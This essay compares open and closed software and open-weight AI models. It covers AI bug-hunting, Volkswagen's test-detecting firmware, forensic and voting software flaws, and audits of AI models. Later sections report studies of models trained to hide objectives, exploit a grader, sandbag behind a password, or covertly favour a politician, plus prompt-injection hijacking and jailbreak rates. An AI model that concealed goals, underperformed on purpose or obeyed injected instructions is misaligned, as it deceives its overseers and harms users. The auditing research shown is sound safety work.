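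*Closed source versus open source in a model of software bug dynamics* presents a mathematical model in which open projects with less skilled programmers could eliminate their bugs as quickly as closed ones, although the number of bugs swung widely if the programmers were too unskilled. The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. None of this work establishes that publishing a program's source code makes it safer overall.

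### AI joins the reviewers

AI reviewers have greatly increased the number of faults found in open code. In August 2025, Google announced that its Big Sleep system had found 20 vulnerabilities in open projects. The same month, AI systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, found 18 real vulnerabilities while searching for ones the organisers had planted. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had found more than 500 vulnerabilities with its Claude Opus 4.6 model, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code*.

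Anthropic then used a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave the model a program and its source code, asked it to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code and run experiments. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file.

One of the flaws they found had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings.

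Another flaw had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video library that has been tested with millions of random files. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". In a frame with 65,536 slices, a real slice would get that number, and the program would write to the wrong part of its memory. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so the problem never arose by chance. The researchers did not consider this flaw critical. They argue that AI makes it practical to search even source files that people would skip because "obviously someone would have checked that before".

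### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also scanned open projects itself. The table compares its May figures for these projects, from *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), with the figures it published in November (Anthropic, 2026).

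| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible vulnerabilities and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious, so the rate may differ for the rest. The confirmed total includes faults that somebody had already reported and faults that maintainers don't intend to fix.

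VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the argument, but even by Anthropic's count, maintainers have patched only about one in eight reported flaws.

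Confirming faults, fixing them and releasing the fixes now takes longer than finding them, and in open projects this work often falls to volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Mozilla, which has paid staff, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview.

Stenberg, who works on curl with a small team, used to receive AI reports about functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he wrote that by October 2026 the reports were typically accurate, so he could not in good conscience ignore them. That month curl received about ten a day for a time, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Anthropic rated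 44 of them as low severity and one as medium. VulnCheck reports that of 34 that curl had published, the project decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six, and had yet to assess nine.

AI reviewers also miss faults. In August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool also listed no faults. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that the security company AISLE then ran its own system and sent him 29 reports, six of which became published vulnerabilities. AISLE was advertising its product, but the result fits the earlier arithmetic. A thousand copies of one model are not independent reviewers, and they find many of the same faults. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered some of its totals after discovering that many of its reports were duplicates.

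### Attackers can read it too

Publishing source code also helps people who want to exploit its faults, and AI lets them work faster. Attackers can learn from a patch where the fault was, and many users take weeks or months to install it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities. It selected 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them.

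Maintainers usually keep a serious flaw secret until a fix is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this secrecy now offers less protection, because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Open projects are especially exposed, since they often write and discuss their fixes in public.

Curl has nevertheless become more open. Since 26 October 2026 it has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public and kept only the more serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explains that the maintainers were overloaded and that handling reports in public lets anyone help assess them. He judged that the extra help was worth the risk of informing attackers about minor flaws.

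So far, there is little sign that attackers are using the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic by November and knew of attacks using only two of them, although other attacks may have gone unnoticed.

Keeping the source secret is also becoming a weaker defence. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from the executables of closed-source programs and then search it for faults. They found vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including flaws that gave them full control of a smartphone.

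## What came to light when closed software was examined from outside?

The owner of a closed program decides who may examine it, so outsiders mostly have to rely on official checks such as a laboratory test or a certificate. In the cases below, outsiders ran their own examinations and found faults that the checks had missed. These cases don't show how often closed software hides something serious, because an examination that turns up nothing rarely makes the news. But they let us compare kinds of access, since some of these outsiders could only measure a car's exhaust and others could read every line of a voting system's code.

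### Volkswagen's emissions software

Before a new car model goes on sale in the United States, it must pass an emissions test in a laboratory. The car runs on rollers, following a set speed profile, while instruments measure its exhaust. The main city test lasts 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. Regulators publish these details so that anyone can repeat the test fairly, but this means manufacturers also know exactly what a test looks like.

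In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, to measure what diesel cars emitted in use. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits their work with raising the first questions about Volkswagen. The researchers could tell that emissions of nitrogen oxides were too high without access to the cars' software. But their measurements couldn't show whether the software or a faulty part caused the excess. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and admitted the real cause only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models.

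On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected when they were being tested and turned the emission controls fully on only then. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 cars in the United States had this software, and Volkswagen admitted to 11 million worldwide, as Scientific American reported. The company later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

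The notice named some of the signals that the software used to recognise a test, such as the car's speed and how long the engine had been running, but did not set out the detailed logic. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked this out from the firmware, the software installed in the car's engine computer:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The limits were so wide that almost any start passed, and the car then ran in its clean mode.
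2. The software tracked the time and the distance driven. It compared them with several pairs of curves, each of which set the least and the greatest distance a car would have covered at that moment in a particular official test.
3. Once the car had strayed outside every pair of curves at least once, it could not be following any of those tests. The software then switched to settings that polluted more.

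Volkswagen's cars kept emissions low until the software could rule out an emissions test, so they rarely risked failing one. If the software mistook an ordinary drive for a test, Volkswagen lost very little. Bosch, which made the engine computer, called this logic the "acoustic condition" in its documentation.

Neither Bosch nor Volkswagen gave the researchers the source code. The researchers got some of the firmware from a website that Volkswagen runs for repair shops, and the rest from forums where car enthusiasts trade files for altering their engines. Bosch's technical documents had leaked to the same forums. The researchers could not be completely certain these were authentic, but they checked important parts against the firmware.

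They then wrote a program that searched firmware for the paired curves. It successfully analysed 924 versions, averaging less than two minutes each, and found the test-detecting logic in 406. In 333 of those, at least one pair of curves was active.

Four versions of the software, apparently released in December 2014, also checked the steering wheel. A car tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered, so turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second counted as evidence that the car was not undergoing some of the tests. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then, but exhaust measurements could not have revealed that someone was still refining the deception.

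The researchers also found a cruder, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X by studying the firmware themselves. Their program searched only for curves, so it could not have found this device.

Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, concluded that testing cars on rollers "is just not enough anymore", according to UC San Diego. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the limits they had met in the laboratory. The University of Michigan explains that their manufacturers had not hidden the responsible software but claimed that it qualified for a legal exemption. Access to the code could not settle that dispute about the law.

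### The EPA's case for keeping owners out

Two months before it accused Volkswagen, the EPA had argued against giving car owners access to this kind of software.

American copyright law forbids people to break a digital lock on a copyrighted work, including the software in their own car, even if they never copy the work illegally. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may grant exemptions. In 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked for two exemptions, one to let owners diagnose, repair and modify their vehicles and another to protect safety and security research.

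General Motors, John Deere and several trade associations objected, arguing that owners could already go to authorised repair shops and that some would use the access to get around emission limits (Federal Register, 2015). The U.S. Copyright Office reports that it consulted the EPA, which replied on 17 July that it opposed any exemption. The EPA explained that owners often modify vehicles to get more power or better fuel economy, and that these changes increase pollution.

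Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM In Telling Copyright Office That Copyright Should Stop* quotes part of the letter. The EPA doubted that owners needed the exemptions and wrote that the locks prevented unlawful tampering "whether or not they are designed for this purpose". It also said it could act more effectively against companies selling tampering equipment if breaking the locks remained illegal. Techdirt objected that tampering with emission controls was already a crime under another law, and that copyright did not exist to make the EPA's job easier.

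The EPA was right about tampering. The EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that owners and workshops removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 trucks in about a decade, close to the number of Volkswagens in the American case. Over their lifetimes, these trucks will emit more than 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides. Removing the hardware almost always required new software to keep the engine computer from reacting to the missing parts. The estimate assumes that each sale of such software led to one altered truck, and it covers only sellers the EPA had investigated, so the true number may well be higher.

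But the locks did not prevent this tampering, even though the ban on breaking them had no exemption for car owners for most of that decade and removing emission controls was illegal throughout. The locks also hindered anyone who wanted to check Volkswagen's software. The EFF argued that copyright law had shielded the deception from watchdogs. This is plausible, but nobody can know whether a researcher with clear legal permission would have found it sooner. The firmware was already circulating on the forums, and the people who first noticed the problem didn't use it.

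In October 2015 the Librarian granted both exemptions. Owners could break the locks for repair and lawful modification, but they couldn't hire someone else to do it, and any change had to comply with emissions and safety rules. Researchers could look for security flaws, but only in a controlled setting that avoided harm to the public. Both exemptions for vehicles took effect a year later, to give the EPA and other agencies time to prepare.

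The argument was much like the current one about AI. A lock that prevents users from harming others also prevents outsiders from catching misconduct by the manufacturer, and regulators who worry about users may overlook the manufacturer. The Librarian's decision also shows that permission to study a program can carry different conditions from permission to change it.

The comparison has limits. Companies that sold tampering software restricted each copy to one truck so they would be paid for every sale. This gave the EPA a fairly small number of businesses to pursue, and it based its estimate on the sales records of 26 of them. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model, however, can give the result away to everybody.

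The EPA has since become friendlier to owners. In February 2026, the EPA (2026) told makers of farm equipment that they could not use the Clean Air Act as a reason to withhold repair tools or software, because the law lets owners temporarily override emission controls during a repair. In July, the EPA (2026) issued similar guidance for road vehicles but left proprietary software code protected. In *Freedom to Fix* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter finds little new policy in this guidance. A bigger change came in January, when the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop criminal charges for tampering. Owners therefore have better access to repair tools and less reason to fear prosecution, but the public still has no right to inspect the code, which would reveal cheating like Volkswagen's.

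### Software as evidence in court

In *State v. Chun*, New Jersey drivers facing drunk-driving charges challenged the Alcotest, a state-approved breath tester that police used. Its manufacturer, Draeger, considered the source code a trade secret. The case reached the state's Supreme Court, and software firms working for the two sides examined the code.

The defence's firm, Base One, criticised how the device averaged a series of readings. It averaged the first two, then averaged the result with the third, and so on. With four readings, the last counts for half of the result and the first for an eighth. Base One's report wrongly said that the first reading had more weight, which shows that outside reviewers also make mistakes.

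In 2008 the court ruled that the Alcotest was reliable enough to use as evidence, subject to conditions. It was not persuaded that most of the defence's complaints mattered. But the examination had found a programming error that the state's approval process had missed. The error could produce a wrong result when a driver had to give a third breath sample, and the court ordered it corrected.

A more serious problem came to light in New York, where the city's medical examiner had written a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool for samples that contain DNA from several people. It calculated a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the sample would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if a stranger had. The program calculated a ratio for each of several locations on the DNA and multiplied them.

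For years the medical examiner's office refused to let defence experts see the code. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to show it to the defence expert in Kevin Johnson's case, on condition that the expert kept it secret. The expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes left locations out of the calculation without any notice. The office had added this function after the tests it used to win approval from the state's forensic science commission.

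Leaving out a location can change the result a great deal. Suppose three locations give ratios of 10, 8 and 0.2, for a combined ratio of 16. The 0.2 points away from the suspect, and if the program drops that location, the combined ratio rises to 80.

In 2017 the judge lifted the secrecy order at the request of ProPublica, a news organisation, which published the code, allowing others to measure the effect. Matthews and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, ran samples from the office's own validation study and found that 104 of 439 triggered the function. The function tended to shift results towards implicating people whose DNA was not in the sample. By then the city had used the program in more than 1,300 criminal cases and replaced it with another.

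Cybergenetics, a private company, makes a competing program called TrueAllele. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey man accused of murder asked to see the program's source code. The company offered to let his expert read it under supervision and take only handwritten notes, with a liability of $1 million if anything leaked. It argued that competitors could profit from the code and that many validation studies had already shown the program was accurate. It also pointed out that the code had about 170,000 lines, which would take one person eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

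An appeals court nevertheless ruled in 2021 that Corey Pickett's lawyers were entitled to examine the code under a protective order. The court did not find any fault in TrueAllele, but it cited the New York program as a reason to look. That is a good answer to the company's argument about validation, because a validation study can show that one version of a program worked on the chosen samples, but not that nobody has changed the program since. The length of the code is a better objection to relying on reading alone. An expert who can also run the program may quickly find where its results look wrong and then read only the relevant part.

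A protective order also addresses most of the concern about trade secrets, because it bars the expert from passing the code to a competitor. But it also keeps other defendants from learning what the expert finds. In New York, researchers could not measure how often the hidden function affected results until the judge lifted the order.

### Swiss Post's voting system

In February 2019 Swiss Post published the source code of an internet voting system it had bought from the Spanish company Scytl. Swiss rules required publication before the system could be used more widely. At the same time, Swiss Post invited people to attack a running copy of the system, and about 3,200 signed up. None of them managed to change a vote.

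The people who read the code had more success. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found a flaw in how the system shuffled votes. A server mixes up the encrypted votes so that nobody can connect a vote to a voter. It must then prove mathematically that it output the same votes it received, without revealing how it shuffled them.

This kind of proof relies on commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because the server fixes a number in advance without showing it. In simplified form, to commit to a number *m*, the server picks a random number *r* and publishes

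C = g^m · h^r

where g and h are fixed public values. The server cannot later pretend that it chose a different number, provided that it does not know how g and h are related. But suppose it knows a number *x* for which h = g^x. Then C = g^(m + xr), and the server can claim any other number m′ by choosing r′ so that m′ + xr′ = m + xr. The envelope now opens to show whatever the server likes.

Scytl's code did not ensure that the public values were chosen in a way that ruled out such a secret relationship. Whoever ran the shuffling server could therefore have replaced votes and still produced a proof that passed every check. Two other researchers found the same flaw independently. Further flaws emerged within weeks, including one in the part that let voters check their own votes. Some cantons were already using that part. Swiss Post withdrew the system before the national vote in May.

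The audits Swiss Post had commissioned did not report these flaws. Swiss Post then said that somebody had pointed out the shuffling flaw in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. If so, a private review had found the flaw, but nobody outside could see that the repair was incomplete.

Swiss Post replied that an attacker would have needed control of its secure computers and help from several insiders. This was true, but the proof existed so that voters would not have to trust those insiders. Thousands of people attacking from outside missed the flaw, which let the operator cheat, because they were testing whether a stranger could break in.

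Swiss Post had set conditions for reading the code, including rules about when readers could publish their findings, but copies soon circulated without those conditions. Swiss Post later developed a new system, published its code more openly and offered rewards for finding faults. Swiss voters began using the new system in 2023. Swiss Post evidently decided that, at least for a public election, having outsiders find faults was more valuable than keeping the code secret.

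### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture built the first version, and the city developed it further. The model gave each of about 30,000 people a risk score based on 315 pieces of information, including age, sex, family situation and command of Dutch. Some of this information came from caseworkers' subjective judgements. People with the highest scores could face an investigation and lose their benefits.

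Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, had asked authorities in several countries for models of this kind. Most refused, often because they thought fraudsters would learn how to avoid detection. Rotterdam gave the journalists the trained model and the code to run it, which is roughly the access people have to a language model with open weights.

For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED could give the model an invented person, change one detail and see how the score changed, rather than infer its behaviour from a few known decisions. They showed that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise the score. The model had been trained on about 12,700 earlier investigations, so if caseworkers had investigated some groups more readily than others, it could reproduce that pattern.

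Rotterdam's official checks had partly worked. The city's audit office had warned in 2021 that the model might produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. The warning did not establish how the model had treated any particular group, but the journalists were able to measure this.

It is reasonable to worry that people will game a published model by changing details that are easy to change, such as an answer on a form that affects their score. That worry is a weak reason to hide how the model treats women or parents, who can hardly change their sex or the fact that they have children to avoid an investigation.

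### The user is often not the person harmed

The free software movement wants a program's users to control it. In most of these cases, giving users control would not have given the code to the people who needed it.

| Software | Who used it | Who needed to examine it | Would the four freedoms have given them the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's engine software | Car owners | Owners, regulators and people breathing the exhaust | Owners, yes; others only if an owner shared it |
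| Alcotest | Police | Accused drivers | No |
| Forensic Statistical Tool | The city's laboratory | Defendants | No |
| TrueAllele | Its developer, for the prosecution | The defendant | No |
| Swiss Post's system | Swiss Post, the cantons and voters | Voters and independent experts | Only the parts that ran on voters' own computers |
| Rotterdam's model | The city | Welfare recipients | No |

New York's medical examiner wrote the Forensic Statistical Tool, so the office had all four software freedoms, and it used its control of the program to refuse defendants access. Copyleft would not have given them access, because they received only a number and not a copy of the program.

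Software freedom would have helped indirectly in some cases. If the Alcotest had been free software, New Jersey could have handed its code to the drivers without asking Draeger, and could not have blamed the company for refusing. Any police force with a copy could have published the code, though none would have been obliged to.

In 2022 Zoë Kooyman, executive director of the Free Software Foundation, wrote that the foundation was still working out what it could usefully say about how unjust algorithms relate to software freedom.

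Other areas of law give affected people a more direct claim. In the Open Source Initiative panel discussion *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?*, EFF lawyer Kit Walsh argued that due process entitles people to a rational explanation when a government uses machine learning in a decision about their rights. She thought it might be unlawful for the government to use some tools for some decisions. Such a right depends on how the decision affects a person, regardless of who owns or uses the software.

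Outside examination doesn't necessarily require publication. Pickett needed an expert to examine TrueAllele, which a protective order could allow without publication. Swiss voters needed assurance that nobody could secretly change an election result, which is difficult to provide if only people chosen by the operator may check. Publication also attracted cryptographers whom Swiss Post had not hired. The same question of who may check arises when an AI company decides which auditors may examine its models.

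### AI makes locked devices easier to open

Contag and colleagues needed leaked documents and extensive expertise to understand Volkswagen's firmware. AI is now making this kind of work easier. Gingerich (2026), in *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering*, reports for the Software Freedom Conservancy that more and more people are gaining access to devices whose manufacturers tried to keep them out. Nearly all of them say they used a language model.

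One example is the Zyxel XS1930, a network switch sold with proprietary software. Installing a free replacement used to require changes to the hardware. Developers used a language model to understand the format of the switch's update files, and owners can now install OpenWrt, a free operating system, through the switch's own web page in a couple of minutes. They will be able to keep the switch secure after Zyxel stops supporting it. Gingerich lists similar successes with a guitar amplifier, the Meta Quest headset and the Nintendo Switch 2.

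The developers of the Zyxel replacement used AI only to understand the format, and they installed software that people had written and reviewed over decades. In many of the other projects, a language model also wrote the replacement software, with little or no human review. Gingerich considers this very dangerous, and agrees with Jason Koebler, a journalist at 404 Media, that people will inevitably install badly written and insecure software on critical equipment.

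In 2015, the EPA wanted to preserve the legal ban on bypassing car software locks because it made tampering with cars harder. If AI can help an amateur get past a lock, both the lock and the ban will protect less against tampering. They may still deter a university or company that wants to look for wrongdoing, since it has more to lose by breaking the law. Regulators would then have to rely more on measuring vehicle emissions on the road, which works whether the owner or the manufacturer altered the software.

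Reverse engineering, with or without AI, requires a copy of the program. The researchers who studied Volkswagen's software could download it from a repair website. Pickett could not download TrueAllele, and customers cannot download a hosted AI model, since they receive only its answers.

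## What can outsiders learn from a model's weights that conversation with it does not show?

Researchers measured the exhaust from Volkswagen's cars and found that they polluted too much, but learning how the cheating worked required access to the software. Similarly, people checking an AI model with query-only access can send it inputs and read its outputs, while weight-level access also lets them run their own copy, record the calculations inside it and change it.

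Suppose you suspect that a chatbot favours one political party. If it gave even-handed answers to a thousand questions, you still wouldn't know whether it was impartial or you had asked the wrong questions. Someone with the weights has more ways to find out, although none is as straightforward as reading a program.

### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What an outsider can do | A question it helps to answer |
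|---|---|---|
| Query-only | Send inputs and read outputs | How does the model respond to this request? |
| Weight-level | Also record internal activity, fine-tune the model and keep a fixed copy | Does the model have an ability or knowledge that its answers don't show? |
| Training data | Search the text the model learned from | Where did this behaviour come from? |

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Anyone running the model can record them. The simplest tool for interpreting them is a linear probe, which calculates a score:

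s = w · a + b

Here *a* is the list of activations, and the auditor chooses the numbers *w* and *b* using examples that are already labeled. To build a lie detector, the auditor records activations during honest and dishonest answers, then adjusts *w* and *b* until the dishonest ones score higher. The auditor hopes that new lies will also score high. A more ambitious tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. People label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

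The weights also let an auditor calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and use this to search systematically for inputs that cause failures. Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that the model has but doesn't normally use. Because nobody can silently change a downloaded copy, a second laboratory can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model.

Most developers who release a model's weights withhold its training data. Researchers with access to training data have found content the developers overlooked, including child sexual abuse material in widely used datasets.

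### Why questions may not be enough

In 2024 most outside auditors of the leading closed models could only query them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. By querying a model, they can prove that a fault exists but not that it is absent. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors can't rely on the model's explanations of its answers either, because these often don't match how it reached them.

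Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who can only query the model can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users. An auditor who can also see the activations can check whether they encode the user's politics. If no classifier can recover this information, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. This would be stronger evidence against sycophancy than any number of even-handed replies, though a classifier might also fail because it was too simple.

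*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least the ability to query a system, because queries work on any kind of AI system, carry less risk for the developer, and test how the system behaves. Testing behavior is important for hosted models because users interact with filters as well as weights. An auditor who examined only the weights would not know what the filters block.

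### The hidden-objective experiment

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested the value of access in March 2025. They trained a language model to pursue high scores from the system that graded it in training, even by exploiting that system's mistakes. They then trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the successful teams had access to the weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. Simply asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

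This is good evidence that access helps, but it comes from one model and four teams, and it doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. Searching the data may have been easier than examining the weights, because Marks and colleagues had trained the model on documents describing the behaviour they wanted. Someone who downloads a typical open-weight model has no such documents to search.

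### Newer tests give a less tidy answer

People can take part in such an experiment only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent, which can start over each time. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

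| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many answers with the opening words already written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The three most successful methods took the model out of its usual role and did not use activations. A model trained to conceal information as an assistant may reveal it when generating the user's side of the conversation. For example, one model was trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When it had to generate user messages, the users in them said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer.

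Sheshadri and colleagues class these methods as "black-box", but an ordinary chat service doesn't let its users apply any of them, while anyone who runs the weights can. So the experiment is a poor argument for the query-only access most people have. It better supports the idea that the main benefit of having the weights may be the freedom to run the model however you like.

Examining a model's internals helped in some cases. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts using ordinary chat, and in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder. But on the models that had been hardest to make confess, the agent did slightly worse on average with tools that used activations, partly because misleading results distracted it.

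In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) asked when tools for examining a model's internals add anything to questioning it. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten listed facts. An investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some were not trained to explain it, and some confidently described a different rule.

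When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, tools that measured how strongly each fact affected the decision improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other popular tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add:

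gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

*I* is the information the tool provides about the model's next decision beyond what the investigator already has from the earlier decisions and any explanation. The result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats, the unit used for *I*. A tool that provides 0.005 nats can improve accuracy by at most five percentage points. Internal tools are therefore most useful where questioning the model reveals little.

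A model can also sandbag, or do badly in a test on purpose, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and probing their activations, but classified only one correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

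The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it didn't reliably distinguish the two kinds. An evaluator who mainly wants to know what a model could do may not need to distinguish them, and can fine-tune every model before testing it.

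Other hidden behaviours are easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to covertly favour a particular politician in certain conversations. Five standard questioning techniques never detected this until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then the highest detection rate was 17%. An AI monitor reading samples of the data could pick out the planted examples, though less precisely when they made up only about 3% of it.

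The value of access also depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal and colleagues varied how much of a model an auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large a detection program it could train. Extra queries and computing helped more than seeing inside the model when measuring whether simple classifiers treated two groups differently. Access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted a false answer for the model's real one. Most of the benefit in detecting lies by language models came from the first layer of activations, and seeing more did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

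Some methods that examine a model's internals appear very effective in favourable conditions. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method tested on models trained to promote odd causes, including a fictional dessert brand. The method compared each model's activations with those of reference models and ranked the planted objective first in all six paired runs. But the test used conversations in which the model was already promoting the cause, and a real auditor may not know which conversations to examine.

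In nearly all of these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour through narrow fine-tuning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools which work on such models may not work on behaviour that arises naturally. The best way to find out is to examine models that developers have released.

### What outsiders found in DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models, one of which was also open-weight. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports results from 19 benchmarks.

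The most serious findings concerned security. An attacker can plant instructions in an email that tell the AI agent reading it to abandon its task and do something else. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When the evaluators used a common technique for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

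CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less on average, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices.

CAISI had an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced that the results proved "American AI dominates". But because DeepSeek's models are public, DeepSeek cannot stop other researchers from repeating the public tests on the same weights, though they cannot repeat the tests that CAISI keeps private.

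These results all describe how the models behave in use, so an outsider could in principle have learned most of this through queries. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) went further in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asking whether Chinese models have learned the facts they leave out of their answers. They prepared 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and mainly studied two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

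Qwen3 usually gave false or evasive answers but was occasionally truthful, which suggested that training had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. The researchers drew out much more of it with methods such as having the model continue a plain document in which a censored AI answered a question and an unbiased one then corrected it, and fine-tuning the model on examples of honesty unrelated to China. Their strongest techniques also worked on DeepSeek's R1-0528. Probes could detect many of the false answers from the model's activations, but asking the model to judge its own answers worked about as well.

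No technique removed all the falsehoods. The researchers also took their reference facts from an American model and had another one check them, so the scores partly measure agreement with those models. Still, nobody planted this behaviour for an experiment. The study shows that outsiders can find knowledge that a developer trained a widely used model not to share.

### Newer government evaluations

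In July 2026, CAISI examined GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, three weeks after its release. It judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, roughly equal to an American model released six months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the evaluators downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers. They first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly.

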